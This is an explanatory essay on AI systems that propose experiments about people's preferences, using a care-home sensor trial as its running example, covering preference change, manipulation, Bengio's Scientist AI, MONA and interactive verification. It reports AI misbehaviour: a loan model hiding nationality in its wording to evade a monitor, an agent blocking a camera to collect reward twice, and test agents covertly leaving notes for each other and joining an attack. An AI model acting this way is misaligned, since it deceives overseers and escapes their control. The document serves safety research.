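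The remedy is a control group that rates everything twice and chooses only afterwards, so that any gap between their two ratings can't be an effect of choosing. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four studies that used this or another suitable control and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the usual experiments. In one of the four, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed up for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown strings of nonsense letters. They later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman) also analysed experiments that avoid the error and concluded that the effect is real.

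### Two trials with the same data

A similar confusion, this time about what each resident wants, can arise at the end of a sensor trial. Suppose a service has 100 residents, of whom 30 want monitoring and 70 don't. The popular nurse from the steering study asks them all, and 30 of the unwilling residents say "yes" to please her. She reports 60 "yes" answers, half of them false.

Now suppose that her question is accurate, but she asks it after a three-month trial in which 3/7 of the unwilling residents have come to accept monitoring. She again reports 60 "yes" answers. In both cases,

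P("yes" | wanted monitoring at the start) = 1

P("yes" | didn't want it at the start) = 3/7

Bayes' rule uses only these two probabilities to infer what a resident wanted at the start, so it gives 0.5 for anyone who says "yes", whichever story is true. Repeating the trial with a thousand more residents wouldn't help the managers distinguish the stories. But if the managers keep the sensors for all 60 residents who said "yes", then under the first story 30 of them have sensors they never wanted, while under the second all 60 now accept them.

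Extra measurements can separate the two. The table gives the number of "yes" answers per 100 residents, assuming people answer a secret ballot truthfully.

| Measurement | The nurse's question misreads 30 residents | The trial changes 30 residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse asks at the end of the trial | 60 | 60 |
| Nurse asks before the trial | 60 | 30 |
| Nurse asks a similar group that had no sensors | 60 | 30 |
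| Secret ballot at the end of the trial | 30 | 60 |

The managers should use the ballot as well as one of the other measurements, because residents may start saying "yes" out of politeness only after the nurse has spent three months looking after their sensors. The nurse would then get 30 "yes" answers before the trial and 30 from the group without sensors, the same counts as if the trial had changed people's minds, and the managers could learn only from the ballot that it hadn't.

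People also change their answers when nothing has happened to them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to decide which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the 60 cases in each session were repeated in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case was hard. If 10 per cent of the care service's residents changed their answers in this way, seven of the 70 unwilling ones would switch to "yes" without any trial, and three of the 30 willing ones would switch to "no". By comparing the trial with a group that had no sensors, the managers could avoid crediting the trial with those seven switches to "yes".

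Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices can't show which, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. The managers have the same problem with a resident who privately says "no" in March and "yes" in June. If she says she used to think the sensor recorded her conversations and now knows it doesn't, she has corrected a mistake. If she says she has stopped noticing it, the trial may have changed what she wants. Her explanation isn't conclusive, because people can be wrong about their own reasons.

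The managers could also show a third group what the recordings contain and introduce them to people who have lived with monitoring, without installing sensors in their homes. If as many of them change their minds as in the trial, information is probably enough to explain the change. If few do, residents may have learned something from the trial that they could learn only from experience, or the trial may have worn down their resistance.

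Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study the first possibility mathematically. Their observer watches someone who has a reward function but is still learning how to act on it. In one version, the person's average result eventually catches up with that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In another, the person gradually comes to choose better options more often than worse ones. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their approach would suit a resident who is finding out what she wants, but not one whose wishes are changing, because the observer looks for a single underlying reward function.

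### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues, who describe Bob and the conspiracy theories, give a formal model for people whose preferences change. They describe the person's state of mind by θ, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. When the AI takes an action a, the probability of the next situation s′ and the next state of mind θ′ is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. The model leaves open which of these reward functions should be used to judge what the AI does.

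For a hypothetical resident, a month with a sensor is worth −1 while she is unwilling and +1 once she is used to it, and a month without one is worth 0 either way. She takes three months to get used to it, and without the trial she would have stayed unwilling. The managers are comparing a year with the sensor to a year without it.

| Whose judgement counts | Value of a year with the sensor | Decision |
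| --- | --- | --- |
| Hers in each month as it happens | −3 + 9 = 6 | Install |
| Hers at the start | −12 | Don't install |
| Hers at the end | +12 | Install |
| Hers as it would have been without the trial | −12 | Don't install |
| Both of hers, and both must agree | −12 and +12 | Don't install |

Under the rule of judging each month as it happens, the verdict depends on how far ahead the managers look. The sensor is worth −1 over five months and +1 over seven. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one +100, so an AI that follows this rule converts him if it looks at least three steps ahead. Shortening the horizon doesn't always solve this, because some influence has immediate benefits and does harm later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets attention today but makes people trust the recommendations less.

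A rule that judges outcomes only by the preferences people have at the end gives the AI the most freedom to influence people. Carroll and colleagues note that standard training on human ratings resembles this rule, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. A satisfaction survey at the end of a sensor trial has the same weakness.

Judging by a person's initial preferences doesn't remove the incentive to influence people either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he became. In the care service, a resident might ask for monitoring to feel safe, then find that the sensor makes her anxious all night. A learner that followed her original request would leave the sensor on.

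Carroll and colleagues' most cautious proposal is to allow a policy only if every self the person might become thinks it at least as good as doing nothing. This often leaves doing nothing as the only option, as in the last row of the table. They also point out that the same influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If the sensor were a hearing aid that annoys its owner for three months and then lets her join in conversations, most people would side with her later self. The managers therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is desirable.

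### When influence becomes manipulation

Residents might accept that a trial will change them but still object if the learner chose it because it would change them. Definitions of manipulation refer to incentive, intent, covertness and harm (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023), all of which are hard to establish.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking whether any path leads from the AI's actions, through a person's state of mind, to its reward. A learner that scores better when residents want monitoring has such a path. But a system may not act on an incentive, and it can also learn manipulative habits without one by imitating manipulative text.

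A system intends an effect if it plans for it rather than causing it by accident. One proposed test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, the designers could tell the learner that residents get used to sensors in two weeks instead of three months. If it then proposed a two-week trial, even though the longer one would still give better evidence, it was probably aiming to get residents used to the sensors. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and many tests require access to the system's model of the world, which may be hard to find inside a neural network.

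Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when people know about the influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The residents can see the sensors, but they may not know that the learner chose three months because people take that long to get used to them. The nurse who runs the trial may not know either. If she doesn't, the influence will still be covert even if she answers all their questions honestly.

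Judging whether an experiment harmed someone requires comparing how they are now with how they would have been without it. Comparing them with how they were before isn't enough, since people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Some influence that looks manipulative may also be beneficial. For instance, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because opting out takes effort. Similarly, if the sensors stay after a trial unless a resident asks for their removal, more residents would keep them, partly because asking takes effort.

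### How far a discussion with AI moves people

A learner that interviews residents itself, or writes the script for the interviews, could influence them without any sensors. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's views changed during an AI-run consultation. Each of 746 Americans divided a budget among four AI safety priorities, took part in a process that produced a group budget, and then divided the money again. They did this with three different processes, in random order. Their own allocations changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they discussed the budget with four AI agents, and by 13.9 points when an agent interviewed them and then spoke on their behalf.

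The difference of 1.5 points is good evidence that taking part in the discussion changed people's views more than sending a representative did. The totals are harder to interpret because all three processes involved AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much people would have changed after thinking alone. The measure also counts changes in any direction, so unsteady answers add to the total instead of cancelling out. AI-assisted discussion doesn't always change people's views. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI suggestions during live chats improved how people felt about political conversations without changing their views on policy.

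The consultation had several of the safeguards that a care service might want. The researchers had ethics approval and informed consent, told the agents to be honest, and had them keep their messages short. People who were going to have a representative gave it their views in an interview before the group discussion, which made them less likely to simply follow the first speaker. Participants' views still changed. They had consented to a discussion, but nobody could have told them beforehand which of their opinions it would change.

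The format also gave some participants more influence than others. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents pulled the group's budget further towards the person they represented if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. An agent's influence also depended on the choice of language model. An organiser could therefore bias a consultation by choosing the speaking order, even if every agent told the truth. This matters outside the laboratory because the city government of Washington, D.C., deployed Deliberation.io, a platform for public discussion, in 2025.

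### What the usual precautions miss

If residents are asked about imaginary situations, they avoid the trial but have to judge life with a sensor from a description the learner may have written. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that people may answer more accurately if the question includes an argument, as in "Do you prefer A or B in light of this?" An argument could help a resident who has never thought about monitoring, but it also lets whoever picks it influence her answer.

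Small trials limit how many people a mistake can hurt, but they also make the mistake harder to notice. If sensors seriously distress one resident in ten, a trial with five residents has a 59 per cent chance of including nobody who reacts that way. With 20 residents, the chance is 12 per cent. An off switch helps because it lets an unwilling resident end her part in the trial at once. It helps less if she leaves the sensor on out of inertia or politeness, and removing a sensor after three months doesn't make her less used to it.

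Asking for consent can make the influence less covert. The managers could tell residents that the trial may change how they feel about being watched, and that the AI that proposed it may favour that change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If a resident says in March that she would hate to become someone who doesn't mind being watched, the managers have a strong reason to leave her out. A resident's approval in June is weaker evidence, since the trial may have produced it. Residents also can't fully understand in March what they are agreeing to, and asking for consent limits the trial to volunteers, who may not be typical.

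An ethics committee would probably catch a plan to disconnect the call buttons. It is less likely to object to a trial that lasts three months instead of one, because the longer trial looks more thorough. Committees that review one study at a time may also miss the combined effect of a series. They could easily approve a questionnaire about falls, a talk from a safety expert and a free trial of sensors separately, although together these amount to a campaign.

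Measuring wishes before and after the trial, with a control group, is the best way to find out how much the trial changed people. The first measurement might affect the residents, for instance by making them think about falls every night. To check, the managers could skip it for half of the trial group and half of the control group. In a service with 100 residents, that leaves 25 in each of four groups, and a difference between two groups would typically be off by about 13 percentage points through chance. The managers could detect a change as large as the one in the example, but not one of 5 or 10 points. The control group may also hear about the sensors from residents in the trial, for instance at breakfast, and this could change their wishes too.

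Even a perfect control group would show only how many residents the trial had changed. The managers would still have to choose between the March and June answers. Before the trial starts, they should write down which set they will follow, because by June they will know which one favours the decision they want to make.

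## Proposers built to have no stake in the result

A short list of studies or a control group limits what a proposer can gain by steering the managers, but doesn't remove its motive to steer them. Another approach is to build a proposer that has no stake in the answer. The most developed version is the Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no goal.

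### Estimating without a goal

The 2025 paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, and argues that an AI needs all three to pose most loss-of-control risks. The Scientist AI has intelligence, can affect the world only by stating probabilities, and is supposed to have no goals. It consists of a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine, which averages over those theories to estimate the probability of a given answer to a question. If the managers asked whether residents want monitoring, it would give "yes" a probability of 0.3.

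Several features of the design are there to keep goals out. Training fits the network to a fixed set of data, so nothing that happens in the care home can raise its score. The inference machine starts afresh with every question and has no memory of earlier ones. Each question also has a single correct probability, given the prior and the data, which leaves no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. (Questions that assume something impossible are an exception, because any answer to them counts as correct, so the system should reject them.)

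A theory could still fit the data while containing hidden instructions. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because the instructions would make the theory longer, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior probability. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system uses any data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a formal safety argument. It also changes how the data enter the system. If a resident tells a nurse that she would like a sensor, the record states that she said so on that date. Whether she really wants one is a separate statement that nobody has observed, and the predictor must consider that she does as one possible explanation of her remark, along with others such as politeness. This labelling is meant to stop the system from treating claims as facts or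 imitating the aims of the people who made them. It doesn't solve the problem that opposite wishes can lead to the same behaviour, because the predictor can still only infer what people want, and that inference depends on its prior.

### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement of the 2026 argument is consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing which saved version to use must not reward or penalise a predictor for the effects of people using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. Training can penalise it for wrongly forecasting how many residents will accept a sensor, but not for the sensors the managers install after reading the forecast.

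Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. For any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and if a predictor forecasts a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that it will go up, that becomes the actual chance. A predictor could drive the number to +10 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever it is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. This world works the same way if up and down are swapped, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give "up" at +3 the same probability as "down" at −3. Driving the number to +10 violates this requirement, but driving it to 0 can satisfy it, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

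The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a setting has, which the paper doesn't analyse. A future with sensors isn't symmetric with one without them, so it is hard to tell how much the formal condition would rule out in the care service.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The system also has a guardrail, which uses the predictor to decide whether to release an answer. For a specified harm H, it withholds the answer if

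logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)] and α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose a proposal to cut the night staff during a trial would raise the chance of a serious failure of care from 1 to 3 per cent. The left side is then 1.12, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the proposal. This is sensible only if silence is the safer option, and silence may not be safer for residents who fall at night.

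Checking answers one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Twenty proposals that each raised the log-odds of the harm by 0.4 would all pass, but if their effects added up, the chance of the harm would go from 1 to 97 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also assume that the guardrail would keep the whole deployment safe if the predictor were perfectly honest. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

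The remaining worry is that training produces a predictor that underestimates the harm. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm, over the whole deployment, by more than an agreed limit. Its main theorem is that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The possible predictors can be grouped by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of any group that is dangerous before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 1,000.

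The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. The case for a small R is that the harms require many errors that fit together. For example, a chatbot that gradually damaged the mental health of 100 users might need its guardrail to miss 100 dangerous turns with each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. C should be small because training that ignores consequences has nothing to guide it towards the dangerous predictors. But nobody can calculate either quantity in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but a search that found none wouldn't prove it.

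The argument works better against a long campaign to escape from the box than against one bad decision about sensors. A single misjudged study might be enough to get unwanted sensors installed, and by the same rough calculation, one predictor in 100 would make that error.

The theorem also measures safety relative to what an honest reasoner would conclude from the data, which may differ from the truth. If no record mentions that sensors frighten residents with dementia, even an honest predictor may miss the danger. The paper does not cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, agents built around the predictor, or interactions among several predictors.

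### Feeding the results back

In the 2025 paper, the results of each experiment join the data and the cycle repeats. The 2026 argument assumes a fixed dataset and no training signal from the predictor's own deployed answers. The cycle can meet these assumptions if the managers finish each round, add the results to the records, and train a new predictor from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow. Training then rewards each predictor only for explaining records that already exist, so it gets no reward for influencing its successor's training data.

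The managers would still risk getting a dangerous predictor in every round. If that risk is at most one in 1,000 per round, the chance of getting at least one in 20 rounds is at most 2 per cent. They would also need a new argument if they wanted to save money by continuing to train the old network. The existing argument that dangerous predictors are rare applies to networks at random starting points, and a network that has already been trained is no longer at one.

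Putting the results into the next question, without retraining, is riskier. The 2025 paper warns that feeding a Scientist AI its own outputs and new observations can turn it into an agent. The predictor has no memory, but the managers' file would serve as one. As a precaution, the paper suggests leaving the AI out of the question, so the managers could describe each study and its result without mentioning who proposed it. This loses no evidence if the proposer chose the study using only records that the predictor also has, because the probability of that choice then cancels out of Bayes' rule.

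Managers could also break the conditions through how they choose between predictors. Suppose they train five, use each for a month and keep the one whose forecasts were most accurate. This selects a predictor for its effects, and favours one whose self-fulfilling forecasts make the residents easier to predict. The 2026 requirement rules this out, so the managers would have to compare the predictors on records from before any of the predictors was used.

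The assumption about the data is harder to meet. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect through the predictor's answers. They think such selection would be difficult and is very unlikely to happen by accident, but in the loop somebody selects new data in every round. If a second, untrusted AI proposes the studies and the predictor only interprets them, that AI may well choose studies for a purpose. For example, it may propose the steering study, which returns "yes" too easily. A perfectly honest predictor would interpret the "yes" correctly, and the managers would still install the sensors. So the predictor's lack of a stake protects the managers only if whatever chooses the studies has no stake either.

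### A generator trained to find information

The Scientist AI's experiment generator learns to propose studies with a high expected information gain. That gain stays the same if the labels "want" and "don't want" are swapped, so the generator has no stake in whether residents want monitoring. It would also choose the trial that is right 90 per cent of the time over the steering study.

But its training does reward a predicted consequence, which is how much people would learn by running the study. The generator therefore falls outside the theorem, which covers only the predictor. The 2026 paper would let a learned component choose tool calls, such as database searches, provided that success means bringing the predictor's answers closer to what the existing data support. But an experiment on residents creates new data and so changes the correct answer.

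Training a generator this way can reward it for making people more predictable. If it measured its uncertainty about residents' wishes only at the end of a trial, it could score well by getting nearly everyone used to sensors. Bengio and colleagues would guard against such tampering by excluding these experiments and keeping the AI's own computations outside the world it reasons about.

That should discourage plans to alter the AI's code. It does less to protect the residents, because their wishes are the source of the information and the world the AI reasons about has to include them. Someone would have to specify which effects on them count as tampering.

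Tying the question to a fixed date would help. If the generator is scored only on information about what residents wanted on 1 March, a trial that persuades nearly everyone to want sensors by June scores almost nothing, because its result barely depends on what they wanted in March. A harsh but revealing study, such as disconnecting the call buttons, would still score well, so the guardrail would have to block it.

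The number of rounds the reward covers also matters. A generator rewarded for its total over 20 rounds could gain by starting with studies that make the managers less cautious. Rewarding it only for the current study removes the incentive to keep the managers happy for the next one.

### Approval before anyone sees the result

Short-sighted training combined with human judgement is the idea behind Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the AI learns to take the action that maximises

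immediate reward + approval

and gets no credit for rewards at later steps. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. It must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

For the care service, a panel of managers and nurses would score each proposal before anyone ran the study, and the score would then be fixed. A learner that used to earn 10 for finding that residents want monitoring, and 1 for finding that they don't, would now earn the same either way.

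Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a language model that handled loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learnt to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than an English applicant's identical ones, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, each step received the same reward as before, but the reward for the decision was not used to train the rewriting step. The model's decisions were then about as accurate as they could be without knowing the nationality.

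*MONA* also reports a small grid world in which an agent can collect a reward twice by blocking a camera. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA in none. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with one that a model had learned from examples. The best version produced no cheating, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. The training runs were very short, and an agent that rarely completes its task has little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

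Approval in advance also gives the learner no reason to propose a study if the panel can't see why it would be useful, however much it would reveal. The learner could explain its reasons before the panel votes, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that such explanations make it easier to win approval for a bad action.

They also prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later rewards but leaves the incentive to influence the current approval. For proposals, the remaining incentive may be the larger problem. In the study where experts carried out randomly assigned research ideas, reviewers who saw only the written ideas rated the language model's 6.00 for effectiveness and the human experts' 4.83. After the ideas had been carried out, the ratings were 4.13 and 4.78. Approval from reviewers like the first group would have trained the learner to write more ideas like the language model's,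 which turned out worse.

The managers may want to correct the panel by showing it how earlier studies turned out. This would probably improve its judgement, but it would also let outcomes affect the reward again, indirectly. If the panel learns to favour the kinds of study that left residents contented, a learner trained on its scores will again have a reason to propose studies that make residents contented, whatever the residents wanted at the start. Using a more capable judge can have a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it.

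If the learner can only pick from a list of 16 studies, with no text attached, it has much less opportunity to persuade the panel that scores its choice. But it also can't propose studies of its own.

### A different system to act on the answer

A value learner often has a stake because it will later act on what it learns. The agent that wouldn't ask whether to bake cakes or kill people avoided the question because it was going to do the easier of the two. If someone else did the baking, and the agent's score didn't depend on the result, the answer would make no difference to the agent. In the care service, one system could propose studies until the question was settled, and then the staff or a different system could arrange the care.

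The separation works only if the second system's success doesn't count towards the first one's reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. A separate model that was no longer being trained made the final decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The model that wrote the summaries soon learnt to signal nationality through their tone, and the other model's decisions came to depend on that signal. A proposer that gets more reward when the monitoring system later performs well would have the same kind of stake, even if another company ran that system.

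The proposer and the actor must also be unable to coordinate with each other. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident in which OpenAI ran AI agents in separate test sessions and expected them to work independently. The agents found they could leave each other notes in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. A proposer and an actor that both read and write the care service's files would have a similar channel.

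Lu and Bengio instead have ordinary software around the predictor receive a goal, make plans and propose actions. The predictor only estimates the consequences of those actions so that the software can block the dangerous ones. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the approach was more compatible with agency than people had realised, and said that his own presentations were partly to blame. The software may even take its plans from an untrusted agent. In that case, the proposer may have a stake in the result even though the predictor has none, and the managers would need to know which part of the system wrote each proposal.

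### Goals that training did not reward

All of these methods remove a reward for steering, but a system might have goals that its training never rewarded, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If developers have given a model a character, it may pursue plans that fit that character even though MONA gives it no reason to. A learner that already aims to get the sensors' network connection would keep that aim, and approval training would teach it to write proposals that get approved.

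Critics of the Scientist AI make a similar point about prediction. One commenter on the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues argued that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its world model doesn't match reality. This could happen without a hidden aim or even a false prediction. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expects the Scientist AI to have the same alignment failures as AI agents.

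Bengio and colleagues reply in the 2026 paper that a dangerous pattern requires the predictor to make many misjudgements that fit together, whether the pattern comes from a goal inside the network or from ordinary error, and that such predictors are rare at every level of accuracy. They add that an explanation that doesn't really support its conclusion would lower the predictor's training score. They accept that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations.

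The reply seems weakest in arguing that dangerous networks are rare. Multiplying the probabilities of 10,000 errors makes sense if the errors are independent, but a single goal could produce all of them. If one network in 10,000 had such a goal, one in 10,000 would be dangerous, however many errors the harm required. The theorem covers this case, since R counts dangerous predictors whatever makes them dangerous, but the informal argument that R is tiny becomes much less convincing. Training might also favour networks that plan, because planning helps to predict people who plan. This could raise the share of dangerous networks even if training never rewards consequences.

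The 2026 design would train the predictor from scratch on the labelled records, instead of starting from an existing language model, so that the predictor doesn't inherit human aims. The paper states what the labelling must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. A care service that wanted a proposer today would presumably have to start from an ordinary language model, which has already been trained on human text and rewarded for pleasing people.

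## How humans can check the proposer's experiments and conclusions

A care service that builds its proposer from an ordinary language model can't assume that the proposer has no stake in the answer, so the managers have to check its work. Suppose the model proposes a month-long trial of sensors, the staff run it, and the model concludes that residents want monitoring. The managers need to know whether accepting a sensor in that trial is good evidence of wanting one. They also need to know whether the model left out a possible interpretation, such as that residents want sensors only in the corridors, and whether its conclusion follows from the results.

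Checking the conclusion against the results is the easiest part. The staff hold the data, the managers can apply Bayes' rule themselves, and readers who see everything and know how the results were produced can't expect to do worse than they would without the study. But the error rates they use may have come from the proposer, and there may be interpretations of the results that nobody has thought of.

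### Checking a rule with less data than it took to find

Computer scientists have long studied how a weak party can check the claims of a stronger one it doesn't trust. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim, and a verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to learning from data.

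Both parties can draw examples from the same population, but the prover may have far more of them, or may be able to choose which cases to look up while the verifier gets random ones. The prover sends a hypothesis h, which is a rule for predicting a yes-or-no label. After some further messages, the verifier either adopts a hypothesis or rejects the whole exchange. It wants a hypothesis for which

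L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

Here L(h) is the share of cases that hypothesis h gets wrong, L(H) is the smallest share that any hypothesis in an agreed set H gets wrong, and ε is the most by which L(h) may exceed L(H). If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, end up with a hypothesis within this limit. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier may adopt a hypothesis outside the limit with probability at most δ, however much computing power the prover has.

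For example, the learner might claim that residents with a frailty score of 40 or more want a sensor and the rest don't, and that this rule is wrong for 30 per cent of residents. The managers can easily check the 30 per cent by surveying about 320 randomly chosen residents across several homes, which will usually give a figure within 5 percentage points of the true one. A far more complicated rule would not need a larger sample. Checking that no better rule exists is harder. An error rate of 30 per cent is respectable if residents' wishes have little to do with frailty, but it is poor if another cut-off would be wrong for only 10 per cent.

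Goldwasser and colleagues solve this with a "certificate of loss", which here requires the managers to check only two percentages. The learner reports that 15 per cent of residents score below 40 and want a sensor, while another 15 per cent score 40 or more and don't want one. A cut-off of 40 or higher misjudges everyone in the first group, and a lower one misjudges everyone in the second. Every cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 15 per cent of residents, so the learner's rule is at most twice as bad as the best cut-off.

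The reduction in data grows with the complexity of the rules. For rules that combine d such cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while a verifier with a prover's help needs only about √d for the same factor-of-two guarantee. With 10,000 cut-offs, the verifier could need a hundredth of the data, but with four the reduction is very small. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the minimum amount of data the verifier needs also grows with √d. For another family of rules, however, Goldwasser and colleagues show that checking takes about as many examples as learning, whatever data the prover has.

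A care service with two or three readings therefore shouldn't expect to save much data. The certificate seems more useful as a form of argument, because the managers can require the learner to support its claim that "no other reading fits better" with a few specific facts, which they can check on residents they choose.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such proofs could also check some scientific studies with fewer resources than repeating them would take. If a study finds that accordion players get more cancer, it should account for the possibility that accordion players are older. Claiming to have done this amounts to claiming that no explanation with more weight on age and less on accordions would predict cancer better. A proof of that claim covers only the explanations in H. If H contains only cut-offs on a frailty score, even a flawless proof can't show whether residents' wishes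 depend on who can see the recordings.

### Questions whose answers the managers already know

A verifier can also catch a dishonest prover by secretly mixing cases it has already settled with the ones it needs help with. Suppose staff have collected 1,000 written comments about life in the home and want the learner to mark each one as for or against monitoring. A nurse picks 60 at random and marks them herself. She then shuffles all 1,000 and gives them to the learner, which can't tell which ones she has marked. If it deliberately mismarks 50, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them is among her 60.

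Goldwasser and colleagues' version rejects after a single mismatch. That is reasonable when every case has a right answer, but residents write comments that can be read in more than one way, such as "I suppose it would please my daughter". An honest learner that read 50 such comments differently from the nurse would fail 96 per cent of the time.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, allow for this. They mention safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness as areas where people dispute whether a true answer exists, and they let the prover and the verifier judge the same case differently. Let κ be a bound on their average disagreement, and let g be the gap between the error the verifier will tolerate in a claim and the error it must catch. Their protocol works if

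g > 2κ

Suppose the managers will accept a claimed percentage that is off by 2 points but want to catch one that is off by 12, so g is 0.10. If the nurse and an honest learner disagree about 3 per cent of the comments, the check still works but needs roughly six times as many of her judgements as it would if they always agreed. If they disagree about 6 per cent, the protocol no longer provides any guarantee.

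The prover's help also does little to reduce a care home's work of interviewing residents, which probably takes more work than marking what they said. In Couteau and colleagues' setting, a verifier who can only collect cases at random has to judge fewer of them with a prover, but still has to collect about as many as it would without one. And the managers only get evidence that this nurse would agree with the learner, though another nurse might not.

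The number of comments the nurse needs to check depends on how close the result is. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) assume that a verifier can consult human judgement, but that doing so takes human effort. They show that spot checks on a single untrusted prover are enough if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. If 600 of the 1,000 comments are marked as against monitoring, 100 marks would have to be wrong for the true result to be a tie, and about 30 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one of them. If the count is 505 to 495, five wrong marks are enough, and she would have to check about 450 comments for the same chance. They cite a proof that no method of this kind works for every computation, because some conclusions depend on every answer. They advise building in redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking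 several people and taking the majority view.

The nurse should also keep her 60 comments secret afterwards. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) points out that a verifier can leak its private data through its messages and its decision to accept or reject. If she tells the learner which marks were wrong, she needs a new sample for the next round.

The same trick can test a study before the staff run it. A proposal might say that residents who don't want sensors will say "yes" to the nurse one time in seven, when the real figure is three in seven. The managers can try the question on 20 residents who have already asked in writing for no sensors in their rooms. If they reject the learner's figure whenever six or more say "yes", they will wrongly reject a true one about 6 per cent of the time and miss the false one about 8 per cent of the time. (People who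 write letters about sensors may be harder to sway than the rest, so the real rate could be higher than the test suggests.)

### Paying someone to find what is missing

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) examines omissions. Its adviser forecasts each option's outcomes and also decides which outcomes to distinguish. Suppose the adviser tells the managers only how many residents will have a serious fall with and without sensors. Sensors reduce falls, so the managers install them. If the adviser had divided the residents who don't fall into those at ease and those anxious about being watched, the managers would have seen that half would be anxious and would not have installed the sensors.

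No scoring rule can reliably get a single adviser to include every distinction that matters. Sometimes the shortest summary is enough, so it must get the highest score in those cases. But the managers can't tell those cases from ones where the same summary leaves out something important, so the adviser can submit it then too.

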